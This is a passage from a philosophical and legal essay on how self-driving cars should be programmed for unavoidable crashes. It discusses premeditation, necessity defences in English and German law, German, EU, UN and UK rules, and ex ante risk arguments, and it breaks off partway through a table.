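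The clearest evidence about self-interest comes from *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021). In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, the researchers asked whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants normally opposed such a policy, but most of that opposition turned into support when they considered which policy they would want if they didn't know their own age.

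Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, recommend the veil for real problems, including the ethics of self-driving cars, and argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. The recommendation is easier to accept than the argument. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of the six people in the invented truck case. Her risk of death is

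$$\frac{5 \times 0.4}{6} \approx 0.33 \text{ if the car brakes}, \qquad \frac{0.9}{6} = 0.15 \text{ if it swerves}$$

so if she cares only about surviving, she will want the car to swerve. But these are just the costs from the objective function with a weight of 1, divided by six. Anyone who thinks that the pedestrian has a stronger claim because he had no part in the danger will say that the exercise has left out his reason. It can correct for a person's interest in being one road user rather than another, but it can't determine whether road users' claims are equal.

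An engineer at the design stage can imagine being the pedestrian, but this does not remove the manufacturer's interest, because she still knows which company pays her.

### Simulation, records, review and revision

A design team can watch a policy fail before anyone is hurt, which a driver couldn't do even if she had a week. Engineers can simulate the truck case thousands of times with different speeds, pavements and numbers of people, and so form opinions about many particular cases rather than just the type. This partly meets Rawls's demand for real cases, though simulated people have only the characteristics that somebody gave them.

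The team can also keep records. Awad and colleagues observe that a driver who survives a crash may never have realised she faced a dilemma. A company can write down which priority it chose, why, and who objected, and the car can store what its sensors detected. But a company afraid of lawsuits may prefer to write down as little as possible.

Outsiders can review the decision when there is a written policy or a set of test results. Rawls wanted everyone concerned to have a fair chance to state their side. No one can identify the future victim in advance, but cyclists, wheelchair users and parents of young children can comment on how a car will treat people like them. Outsiders are also the best protection against the makers' partiality, provided the company doesn't choose them because they agree with it.

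After a crash, engineers can replay the recording, see which trajectories the software rejected, and update the software in every car, whereas a driver can revise only her own habits. But the engineers must first find out what went wrong, and it may have nothing to do with moral priorities. Nyholm recounts a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a white truck that its sensors hadn't properly distinguished from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. Changing how much weight the software gave his life would not have helped. If the fault lies in a learned policy, retraining the network to correct one response may alter others, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests.

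Revision can also make a policy worse. In the invented truck case, suppose a head-on collision kills either all five occupants or none of them, and braking kills nobody 60% of the time. Over many crashes, braking then kills an average of 2.0 people and swerving 0.9. Now suppose the car swerves and kills the pedestrian, and the recording shows that the truck driver regained control a moment later. The death looks pointless, as will six out of ten such deaths. But if the team had good reasons for its weight before the crash, this outcome hasn't changed them. A company that altered its software after every such death would soon have cars that never swerved, even though nobody had chosen that policy.

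The weeks after a fatal crash are also a bad time for considered judgement. Awad and colleagues expect a strong public backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. The company would face grieving parents, lawyers and falling sales, and its engineers would be further from Rawls's conditions than when they wrote the software. To prepare, they can agree before the first car is sold on who will carry out the review and what evidence would justify a change.

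## Excuse and premeditation in morality and law

If the driver in the truck case swerved and killed the man on the pavement, she would have to answer for his death, but she could say that she had panicked. Engineers who wrote the same swerve into a car's software can't say that, and they may have no other defence if their decision was wrong.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of defence, justification and excuse. A justified act is permissible, as when someone breaks a neighbour's window to escape a fire. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it isn't to blame, as when someone walks off with a stranger's coat, reasonably believing it is her own.

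Whether an act is justified or merely excused also affects what other people may do. Anyone may help with a justified act, and on the usual legal view nobody may forcibly prevent it, but the victim of a merely excused act may resist. Suppose a remote operator could cancel the car's swerve in the truck case. The operator shouldn't cancel it to protect the pedestrian if the swerve is justified, but has good reason to do so if people would merely forgive it in a frightened driver.

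### Lin's premeditation argument

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a self-driving car waiting while children cross the road. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind, which might give the car's passenger whiplash. The car turns right to escape, and the truck hits the children, killing some of them. A human driver might have done the same, but Lin thinks the decision is less forgivable in a programmer, who made it far from the scene and perhaps a year or more earlier. In a shorter version, quoted in Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*, Lin says the programmer's instruction "looks more like premeditated homicide".

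The argument has six steps:

1. A driver who responds badly to a sudden emergency acts without forethought or malice, so people usually forgive her.
2. A programmer chooses the car's response with no emergency to deal with.
3. Someone who has time to decide well has a greater responsibility to do so.
4. If the car's response kills someone, the programmer either chose that result deliberately or didn't realise it was possible.
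5. The first could count as premeditated homicide and the second as gross negligence.
6. The programmer is therefore to blame for a death that people would have forgiven a driver for causing.

The first step is true of a driver who simply reacts, provided she didn't cause the emergency by speeding or looking at her phone. The third step is the most convincing. If a team had two years to notice that a rule would send a truck into a group of children, it can't ask for the allowance people make for a driver who had one second to react.

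The weakness is in the fourth and fifth steps, which leave out the most common situation in engineering. A programmer may know that a rule will occasionally kill someone and have good reason to adopt it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars are about to be hit from behind 10,000 times. Dodging when the way is clear prevents 20 deaths but causes one, because one of the cars was shielding someone without anyone knowing. The programmer foresaw a death of this kind, so ignorance does not explain it. But she did not decide to kill anyone, and she would have been wrong to leave the rule out.

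Lin's own case is different because the car has stopped for the children. Its software has already detected them, and checking whether they are still in the road before driving off would take almost no effort. A team that forgot this check has been careless, perhaps grossly so. If a child had instead run out from behind a parked van after the car started moving, "gross negligence" would be far too strong a charge.

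The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which advised the German transport minister, compared collision-avoidance software to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. The comparison works well for accidental deaths but is less helpful in the truck case, where the car works as its makers intended and steers at a man its sensors have detected.

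### Planning for a death and planning to cause one

Premeditation makes a killing worse because it shows a settled decision to kill. A murderer who lies in wait wants the victim to come along, whereas the engineers hope that none of their cars will ever meet the truck and have to apply their rule.

Hoping that the situation never arises doesn't clear the engineers. A burglar may take a gun and plan to shoot the householder if she wakes up, while sincerely hoping that she stays asleep. If she wakes and he shoots her, the killing is premeditated. His plan was murderous because he would have had no right to shoot her even if she woke. So we can't condemn the engineers for premeditation until we know whether it is permissible for the car to swerve when the truck appears. If it is, planning the swerve doesn't make it wrong, but if it isn't, the planning removes an excuse that a driver might have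 had.

Hospitals plan in a similar way. A triage protocol settles which patients will get ventilators if there aren't enough, and the people who write it hope it will never be needed. Nobody accuses them of premeditated homicide, and most people would think worse of a hospital that left the choice to an exhausted doctor in the moment. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, gives other cases in which a state distributes risks of death in advance: vaccination, the allocation of donor organs, and the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War. She concludes that making life-and-death decisions by algorithm doesn't in itself violate human dignity, as long as the risks are fairly distributed.

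These examples show that a decision about who may die can be acceptable even though people made it calmly and in writing, but they don't show that the swerve is acceptable. A patient who doesn't get a ventilator dies of his illness, while the pedestrian was in no danger until the car turned towards him. Vaccination is closer, since it can very rarely kill a healthy person, but the people who run that risk usually get some protection in return. The pedestrian gets nothing from this swerve, though he may benefit from safer traffic in general.

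Lin suggests that whether a company has forethought may depend on how it builds the software. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, he contrasts a response that people program with one that a machine reaches on its own: "One has forethought—and is a deliberate decision. The other is not." This distinction is fair if nobody could have known what the machine had learned. But a team that has measured its trained car's priorities before selling it also has forethought, and a team that avoids the test so that it can plead ignorance later has chosen not to know.

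Designers lose only the excuses that depend on fear and haste. A team that tested thoroughly but missed a fault in a rare combination of fog and reflected light, for example, can still reasonably say that it didn't know.

### Necessity in English law

Necessity is the defence that a person broke the law to avoid something worse. English judges have sometimes treated it as a justification, not only as an excuse for people overwhelmed by circumstances. Such an excuse could never cover a program. Three cases show that the result depends little on whether the killers had time to think.

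In 1884 Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, adrift in a lifeboat and starving, killed the ship's boy and ate him. The boy was already very weak, and they believed they would all die otherwise. The court refused to treat the killing as lawful and convicted them of murder, but the Crown showed mercy and reduced their death sentence to six months in prison.

When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, a man froze on a rope ladder and blocked the way out for people in the water below. After failing to persuade him to move, they pushed him off. No one was charged. This case looks most like the emergencies for which people make allowances, though even here they had time for a short discussion before acting.

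The third case concerned conjoined twins, whom doctors expected to die within months unless surgeons separated them. The operation would certainly kill the weaker twin, Rosie, and would probably save her sister, Gracie. In September 2000 the Court of Appeal authorised it, and one of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. The killing was clearly premeditated, since the surgeons knew whom they would kill and when, and acted after weeks of argument. The case therefore shows that premeditation does not make every killing unlawful.

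The operation was lawful under unusual conditions. Rosie was going to die soon anyway, her body was draining her sister's, and a court had examined the evidence and given permission. In the truck case, the pedestrian would otherwise live and threatens no one, and no court has considered his case. The judgment therefore helps the engineers little, even though it shows that the law can permit a planned killing.

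The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has used the legal doctrine of necessity to work out how driverless cars should distribute unavoidable harm. He hoped that people who disagree about moral theory might agree on principles drawn from law. Keeling argues in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that Santoni de Sio's answer doesn't secure that agreement. Judges disagree about necessity for many of the same reasons as philosophers, so it would be surprising if it did. Court cases about necessity are still useful evidence of what people have been willing to accept when the victims were real.

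### Necessity in German law

German criminal law separates justification from excuse more sharply. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts an imminent danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Breaking a window to save a life qualifies. Most German lawyers refuse to add lives together for this purpose, so the five people in the car don't outweigh the one on the pavement, and killing him is unlawful.

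Section 35 then excuses a person who acts unlawfully to avert an imminent danger to the life, limb or freedom of herself, a relative or someone else close to her. The excuse doesn't apply if she could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it. The traditional example is the plank of Carneades, in which a shipwrecked sailor pushes another off a plank that can support only one of them. The survivor has killed unlawfully, but no court will punish him.

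The driver in the truck case could rely on section 35 if she swerved to save her own life. She would not have to prove that she panicked. Even if she saw the pedestrian clearly and chose her own life over his, section 35 would still excuse her, because few people in her position could do otherwise.

The German rule differs from Lin's explanation. If the driver had resolved the evening before always to save herself, she would still be in mortal danger when the truck came at her, so she could probably still rely on section 35. An engineer who had only one minute to finish the crash software could not rely on it, because neither the engineer nor anyone close to the engineer would be in imminent danger. In German law, then, the programmer lacks the driver's excuse mainly because the programmer is safe, and less because the programmer has more time to decide.

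An excuse is also personal. Anyone who helps an excused person commit an unlawful act needs an excuse of their own, so a manufacturer can't rely on its customer's. It also can't defend itself by arguing that the car did only what the customer would have been excused for doing.

German lawyers discussed trolley cases long before such cases became famous in English. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight wagon heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official switches it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Section 35 doesn't cover the official, who is in no danger and may not know anyone on the train. Welzel argued that he still should not be held culpable, and many lawyers now accept an excuse for such cases that goes beyond the statute. But Welzel was asking whether to punish someone after the act, and his answer doesn't settle what a company should program a railway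 switch to do.

### The hijacked aircraft

The German legislature tried to answer a question of this kind in advance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger aircraft if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon and there was no other way to stop them. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this permission, holding that shooting down the aircraft would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board by treating them as objects "used as a means to save others". Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that the court saw no such violation in killing the hijackers, who had knowingly put their own lives at risk.

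The court did not decide how criminal law should treat a minister or pilot who shot the aircraft down anyway. The legislature may not permit the act in advance, but a criminal court might still excuse the person who did it. A programmer can't be in that person's position, because nobody can write a policy of acting unlawfully and hoping to be excused.

If the ruling applied directly to cars, it would seem to prohibit any law requiring them to kill a pedestrian to save their passengers. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks a law on crash software is different, because a state that regulates traffic is protecting life rather than actively taking it. In her view, the state may require cars to minimise deaths but has no duty to do so. Her distinction is clearest for rules about brakes and speed limits, but a law requiring cars to swerve into bystanders would be closer to the aviation law, whatever its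 purpose. In one way, the pedestrian has an even stronger case than the air passengers, who would probably have died anyway.

A difference in the other direction is that the pilot knows which people he is about to kill, while legislators and engineers deal with risks to people nobody can yet identify.

### The commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 they published twenty rules for automated driving.

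The Ethics Commission's Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission held that nobody can standardise such decisions, or program them to be "ethically unquestionable", because they depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave. A driver who killed one person to save several others would be acting unlawfully but "would not necessarily be acting culpably". Courts reach such verdicts afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission thought programmers couldn't readily turn them into general instructions.

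This is right about culpability. A court may be lenient because the driver was terrified, or because her children were in the back, and neither fact helps a programmer decide where the car should steer. But the court's finding that the act is unlawful doesn't depend on the driver's state of mind. If it is unlawful for a driver to kill the pedestrian to save five people, a program that does so carries out an unlawful act, and there is nobody to excuse. The commission's reasoning therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the one in rule 8, namely that cars shouldn't be programmed to swerve in the truck case.

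The commission also adopted a rule that puts people before property, even though it recognised that this could go wrong, for instance if the property was a road tanker that would spill oil or part of a city's power grid. It did so because the rule was technically feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. The same argument could support a simple rule for dilemmas, so the lack of a rule that fits every case isn't a sufficient reason to leave them without one.

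Rule 9 comes closer to an answer. It bans distinctions based on personal features such as age and sex, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. This last requirement seems to protect the man on the pavement in the truck case. But a legislature has to decide who counts as uninvolved, as von Ungern-Sternberg points out. It could decide that everybody near a road shares the risk of being hit by a car, or only the people in the road, or only those in the car's own lane.

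The members didn't agree on how the parts of rule 9 fit together and asked for further research. They rejected the idea that a car could sacrifice one person to save several. Yet where several people were already in imminent danger, choosing the course that would kill the fewest people seemed reasonable to them. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls the result "rather cryptic". For example, a car whose brakes have failed might have three people directly ahead and one slightly to the left, all within its path. Saving the three is different from turning onto a pavement and hitting someone who wasn't in danger, but a planner can distinguish the two cases only if somebody has defined "already in danger".

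### What the 2021 act leaves open

In July 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on public roads. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take account of the importance of each interest and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger human life, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

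The act thus includes rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. It omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people, and it contains no instruction to save the larger number. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on these dilemmas Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, want regulation to include saving the greatest number, reducing risk, disregarding personal characteristics and limiting deliberate killing. The act prohibits the distinctions that nearly everyone on the commission rejected. Its largest gap, compared with Paulo and Kirchmair's list, is the question of whether to save the greatest number, which had divided the commission.

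A 2022 decree filled part of the gap. Under the decree, a vehicle that can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives must not give those people's protection lower priority than the occupants'. A few years earlier, a Mercedes manager had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

In the earlier invented figures, braking causes an average of 2.0 deaths and swerving 0.9, so the duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving. The decree forbids the manufacturer to count the pedestrian for less than a passenger, but swerving has the lower average even when everyone counts equally. The manufacturer could also decide that a car must never steer towards an uninvolved person, and section 1e does not clearly rule that out. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply with the act, one building cars that swerve and the other building cars that brake.

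When one passenger and one pedestrian are at equal risk, the law prohibits favoring the passenger but doesn't specify what the car should do instead. Von Ungern-Sternberg would use a random generator to choose between one life and another. Lin finds it troubling to leave this choice to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. But a random choice treats both people equally, and it may be the fairest procedure if there is no acceptable reason to favor either. Programming the car to choose randomly is also as much a decision made in advance as programming it to follow any other rule.

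### Whether a company can refuse to codify

A company that follows rule 8 might announce that it has programmed nothing for dilemmas. The ordinary scoring of trajectories would then determine how its car responds to the truck, using weights that the engineers may have chosen for comfort and traffic flow.

The company could instead hand control back to the driver, but she would hardly have time to choose, and she would take the blame for a crash she had barely begun to notice. Lin cites simulator studies in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road. A typical accident allows one or two seconds.

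The remaining option is a simple default. Hölzer largely agrees with Davnall that cars should brake rather than swerve, but only until engineers can predict the consequences of a swerve much better. Hölzer also accepts Paulo and Kirchmair's description of declining to swerve as a conscious decision to let fate take its course.

So a company has to codify some response, but it can do so without ranking the possible victims. It can leave age, wealth and even the number of people at risk out of the software, and adopt a default that other road users can predict. This may be the best way to read rule 8. In the same rule, the commission recommended that an independent public agency investigate crashes and systematically process what it learns. Verdicts on particular cases would then gradually influence later software, much as judges develop the law. This would not help the first victims, but regulators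 would not have to settle every dilemma before the first car is sold.

### Rules on unavoidable harm elsewhere

United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while a person remains ready to take over. Hölzer sets out the regulation's three conditions for swerving to avoid a crash. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. If its predictions are correct, a car that meets these conditions will never swerve into one person to save five. The regulation achieves this by limiting what the car may do, without ranking people.

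The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, resembles the German rules. It forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or subordinating those outside the vehicle to those inside. Under the regulation, the system should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, but the manufacturer decides how much extra protection to give a cyclist.

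The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The act itself contains no rule for choosing between victims.

| | Personal characteristics | Occupants and people outside | Larger and smaller groups |
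|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 act and 2022 decree | No weighting | People outside may not count for less | No rule |
| European Union, 2022 regulation | No weighting | People outside may not count for less | No rule |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not part of the conditions for swerving | A swerve must be as safe as braking for both | A swerve may not cause a collision, whatever the numbers |
| United Kingdom, 2024 act | No rule | No rule | No rule |

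The British standard of a careful and competent driver is hard to apply to the truck case. Such a driver might brake, swerve or fail to see the pedestrian, and a court would probably forgive her for any of these. Her conduct can therefore set a minimum for how quickly a car should notice the truck, but it can't be used to decide whom the car should hit.

The act does change who is responsible for the result. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and so no longer needs an excuse. Responsibility passes to the company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle. It commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. A manufacturer that had measured how readily its car would hit pedestrians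 could be prosecuted for concealing the figure, even though the act has no rule about what the figure should be.

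## Choosing before anyone knows who will be hurt

Engineers who write crash software can't use panic or danger to themselves as an excuse, as a frightened driver can. But some philosophers think the engineers have a justification that the driver lacks. The engineers choose before anyone knows who will be the passenger or the pedestrian in a crash, so a rule that saves more people may improve everyone's chances of survival, including the chances of those it later kills.

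### The programmed ambulance

Frances Kamm's example of a self-driving ambulance, from the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), is an early test of this idea. As Nyholm describes it, Kamm asks whether anyone could ever justify programming the ambulance to put its dying patients first, even if it hits pedestrians on the way.

Suppose a town's ambulances meet a pedestrian stuck in the road ten times a year, each time carrying two patients who will die if the ambulance stops. Each year, 20 patients die if the ambulances always stop, and ten pedestrians die if they always drive on. Any resident who doesn't know whether she will be a patient or a pedestrian is twice as likely to be a patient, so she has a better chance of living if the ambulances drive on.

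In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Fiona Woollard discusses a driverless version of the case with one patient and one pedestrian, on a road too narrow to swerve. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, just as a human driver would. But with one life on each side, driving on wouldn't improve anyone's chances in advance. The town's ambulances are a harder case because driving on would improve everyone's chances. Many people would still be appalled if an ambulance ran over someone in plain view, however many patients it carried. If they are right, a rule can be in everyone's interest beforehand and still be wrong to carry out.

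### Everyone's chances

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin applied the argument to self-driving cars. Take a simplified truck case in which all five passengers die if the car stays in its lane, and the pedestrian dies if it swerves. Six people know that they will fill the six places, but each is equally likely to fill any of them. Each person's chance of death is then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{stay}) = \frac{5}{6}, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{6}$$

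All six have a selfish reason to want a car that swerves. None of them has to believe that five lives outweigh one.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend a rule of minimising harm in much the same way. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that their reasoning closely resembles an older argument for utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of occupying each of the $N$ positions in whichever she chose. If $U_i$ is the utility of position $i$, her expected utility is

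$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,U_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i$$

which is simply the society's average utility. A selfish person with equal chances therefore ranks the options exactly as a utilitarian would. As with the veil of ignorance, giving the six people equal chances already counts their lives equally, so their agreement on the swerve is less impressive than it looks.

Hübner and White also compare the argument to John Harris's "survival lottery" of 1975. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and give the patients the organs. Everyone is more likely to need an organ than to lose the lottery, so the scheme improves everyone's chances of survival. Most people still think it is monstrous, and Hübner and White conclude that a killing can't be justified just because the policy behind it was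 in everyone's interest beforehand.

Christoph Lütge, a member of the German Ethics Commission, used the argument to distinguish crash programming from shooting down a hijacked aircraft. The passengers are already on board when a minister gives the order, and the order doesn't improve their chances. Crash software can lower the risk for road users before any of them is in danger. But the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that the legislature had passed before anyone boarded a hijacked aircraft. Air travellers also spend time in the tall buildings and football stadiums that a hijacker might target, so the statute might have made them safer overall too. If so, choosing early isn't enough to distinguish crash software from the statute.

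### People who never ride

The six people had equal chances only by assumption. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person, if she is in such a crash, is the pedestrian. If the car stays in its lane, she dies with probability $1 - q$, and if it swerves, she dies with probability $q$. Swerving lowers her risk of death only if $q$ is below one half. Someone who never rides in such cars can only be the pedestrian, so her $q$ is 1 and the rule can only harm her.

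Suppose a town of 100,000 people has ten of these crashes over a lifetime, involving 50 passengers and ten pedestrians. Everyone walks equally often, but 10,000 residents never ride in the cars. Each resident's lifetime risk of dying in such a crash is then as follows.

| | Cars never swerve | Cars always swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Resident who rides and walks | 5.6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Resident who only walks | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
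| Deaths in the town | 50 | 10 |

Swerving saves 40 lives, but it also kills, on average, one of the people who only walk. None of them would otherwise have died in these crashes.

A manufacturer could reply that these people still benefit from automated cars, because the cars hit fewer pedestrians in ordinary traffic. Suppose automation halves their risk from ordinary accidents, from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, and swerving adds 1 in 10,000. Their total risk is then 11 in 10,000, which is lower than before. But they would be safer still with cars that were just as careful and never swerved onto the pavement. The cars' general safety could justify the swerving rule only if the town couldn't have the cars without it.

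A rule can leave some people worse off without being unfair, as most traffic laws do. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, a 2020 chapter on roads that automated and ordinary cars share, argues that programmers should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce injuries and deaths. In the town, fairness counts against the swerve because people who only walk get none of its benefit. Supporters of the swerve can no longer say that it is good for everyone, and must argue that the 40 lives matter more than that unfairness.

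### When the victim comes into view

Even with equal chances, the car eventually meets a particular man. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) examines what happens to the argument at that point. Three people are each inside a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone can push a lever to drop the third suitcase in front of the trolley, which will kill the person inside and save the other two.

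If nobody knows who is in which suitcase, pushing the lever cuts each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. If everyone knows that A is on the footbridge, pushing is plainly bad for A. Kowalczyk uses "ex-ante deontology" for the view that one should push in the first case but not the second. A respectable rationale for this view comes from Robert Nozick, who held that moral constraints on harming protect people from sacrifices that bring them no compensating good. When nobody knows who is where, each of the three is compensated for the risk with a better chance of living. Engineers who accept the ordinary prohibition on killing but want their cars to swerve seem to need a view like this.

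Kowalczyk objects that the view leads to absurd behaviour when there is more than one decision to make. Suppose the lever is rusty, so that someone must start pushing at noon and keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 13:15. Starting is in everyone's interest at noon, but once the people in the suitcases look out at 13:00, continuing is no longer in A's interest, so on this view the person at the lever must stop. The trolley then kills the two people on the track anyway, and A has been badly frightened without anyone benefiting.

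Planning ahead avoids this result, because someone who knows she will stop at 13:00 can decide not to start. Kowalczyk then changes the case so that the lever works at once and the agent can push it at either noon or 13:00. If she pushes it at noon, the two survivors must listen to an extra hour of screaming. She knows that she would refuse at 13:00, so she pushes at noon, even though pushing at 13:00 would kill the same person and spare the survivors that hour. Kowalczyk thinks such cases force a choice between an ordinary prohibition on harming and a more consequentialist morality, and favours the latter.

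Engineers who program a car to swerve should be able to defend the swerve as it will look when it happens, and not only as it looks when they write the rule. They don't know who the man on the pavement will be, but they do know that the car will detect someone there before it turns. Because they decide in advance, nobody decides anything at that moment, and the car carries out a rule that a person on the scene might have refused to carry out. That doesn't justify the swerve, because a town could remove the same choice by taking the brake pedals out of its ambulances, and that would hardly make it acceptable to run over a pedestrian.

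### What the man on the pavement can still say

People can also be likely to gain from a rule without having agreed to it. A passenger may accept a company's terms when she books a ride, but nobody asks the pedestrians. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher Kowalczyk discusses, thinks it is hard to weigh a person's interest in surviving against her autonomy. He holds that when nobody knows who is where, one may push the lever but doesn't have to. Kowalczyk replies that it would make no difference if the people in the suitcases were children too young to have autonomy. That seems right about the suitcases, but most pedestrians are adults, and a town could at least consult them before it licensed the cars.

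In *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, Kamm (2016) considers Guido Pincione's proposal that turning a trolley must meet two conditions. Turning it must be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt, and it must satisfy, roughly, Kamm's own principle about how the harm comes about. Under that principle, turning the trolley is permissible even if it kills someone else, because the trolley's turning away *is* the saving of the five. But a bystander may not set off a bomb that pushes the trolley away from the five and also kills one person nearby, even though everyone's chances in advance would be the same in both cases.

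On this principle, the ambulance and the swerving car differ. Driving on is a means of getting the patients to treatment that will save them later, whereas the passengers in the truck case are safe as soon as their car leaves the truck's path. The principle would explain why someone might condemn the ambulance and accept the swerve. But then these judgments depend largely on how the harm happens, and less than it seemed on how early the decision is made.

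Kamm also holds that even if a bystander may turn the trolley, the one person it now threatens may send it back, though this will kill the five. Turning it infringed his right not to be harmed, even if the infringement was justified. Kamm's view suggests that the man on the pavement may likewise raise a steel bollard in front of the swerving car, if he can. Under the usual legal view he may not, because nobody may forcibly prevent a justified act. Kamm points out that the advance argument can't explain the permission either, since people who wanted the best odds would never have granted it. So anyone who thinks the man may defend himself must think that his earlier interest in the rule did not cancel his claim against it.

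### Risks and outcomes in contractualism

Contractualists hold that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. They test a principle by comparing the strongest complaint any individual could make against it with the strongest complaint against the alternatives, instead of adding complaints together. They disagree about what the strength of a complaint depends on. On the ex ante view, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, it depends on the risk a principle imposes on a person beforehand. On the ex post view, it depends on the harm somebody actually suffers.

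The ex post view takes the dead man seriously, but it makes ordinary life hard to justify. If millions of people drive to work, some of them will kill someone, and a death is worse than any one commuter's longer journey. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid adding up harms and benefits work only in a handful of odd cases. If contractualists applied them to everyday conduct that puts others at some risk, the principles "would rule out all action". The ex ante view avoids this result, because the benefit of being able to travel may justify each person's tiny risk of dying.

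The ex ante view doesn't require everyone to gain. In the invented town, a resident who only walks can complain that swerving adds 1 in 10,000 to her risk, but a rider has a stronger complaint, because a ban on swerving would add about 4.6 in 10,000 to his. The cars may therefore swerve. But suppose the ten pedestrians always come from a group of 1,000 street traders who never use the cars. Swerving then gives each trader a risk of 100 in 10,000, so the traders have by far the strongest complaint, even though the rule still saves 40 lives.

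This concentration of risk is central to the debate over identified and statistical lives. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save a particular sick child but care much less about the few extra deaths that result when a tax cut lets hospitals deteriorate. This preference is defensible on the ex ante view, because a trapped miner is almost certain to die without a rescue, whereas better safety equipment might lower each of a thousand miners' risk by only one in a thousand. The obvious reply is that, without the equipment, about one more of those miners can be expected to die, and his death will be just as real and his identity soon known.

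The pedestrian in the truck case is a statistical victim when the engineers program the car. He becomes an identified one on the road, at least in the sense that the car's sensors detect a person in a particular place. His name shouldn't matter, and Setiya makes a similar point about the footbridge, where the ethics would be the same if the people were perfect duplicates or strangers. But the risk to him rises from perhaps 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime to near certainty once the car turns.

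On the ex ante view, whether a rule is acceptable also depends on how much its makers know. If a manufacturer studied who used the pavements and discovered the street traders, it might have to abandon a rule that had seemed fair while everyone's risk looked equal, which gives it a reason not to do the study. Engineers who defend a rule on the grounds that they don't know who the victims will be should at least have to find out which groups the victims are likely to come from.

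### Involved and uninvolved people

Hübner and White think the most important fact about the man on the pavement is that he isn't involved in the crash until the car involves him, and that the selfish argument overlooks this. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's method gives no principled way to exclude bystanders, since a person is as likely to occupy a bystander's position as any other.

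Hübner and White offer two accounts of who is uninvolved, both drawn from early writing on trolley cases. The first, which they take from Philippa Foot, depends on the distinction between killing and letting die. Someone is uninvolved if the car would not affect her by taking no action. The second, which they take from Judith Jarvis Thomson, is based on people's claims. Thomson imagined five railway workmen who had accepted danger for higher wages, and a picnicker on the side track whom the mayor had invited there with a promise of safety. She thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the picnicker, even to save the five. Similarly, someone on a pavement can reasonably expect to be safe there and hasn't chosen to take part in motor traffic.

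The accounts agree about the truck case but not about every crash.

| Person | Safe if the car takes no action? | Stayed out of traffic? |
|---|---|---|
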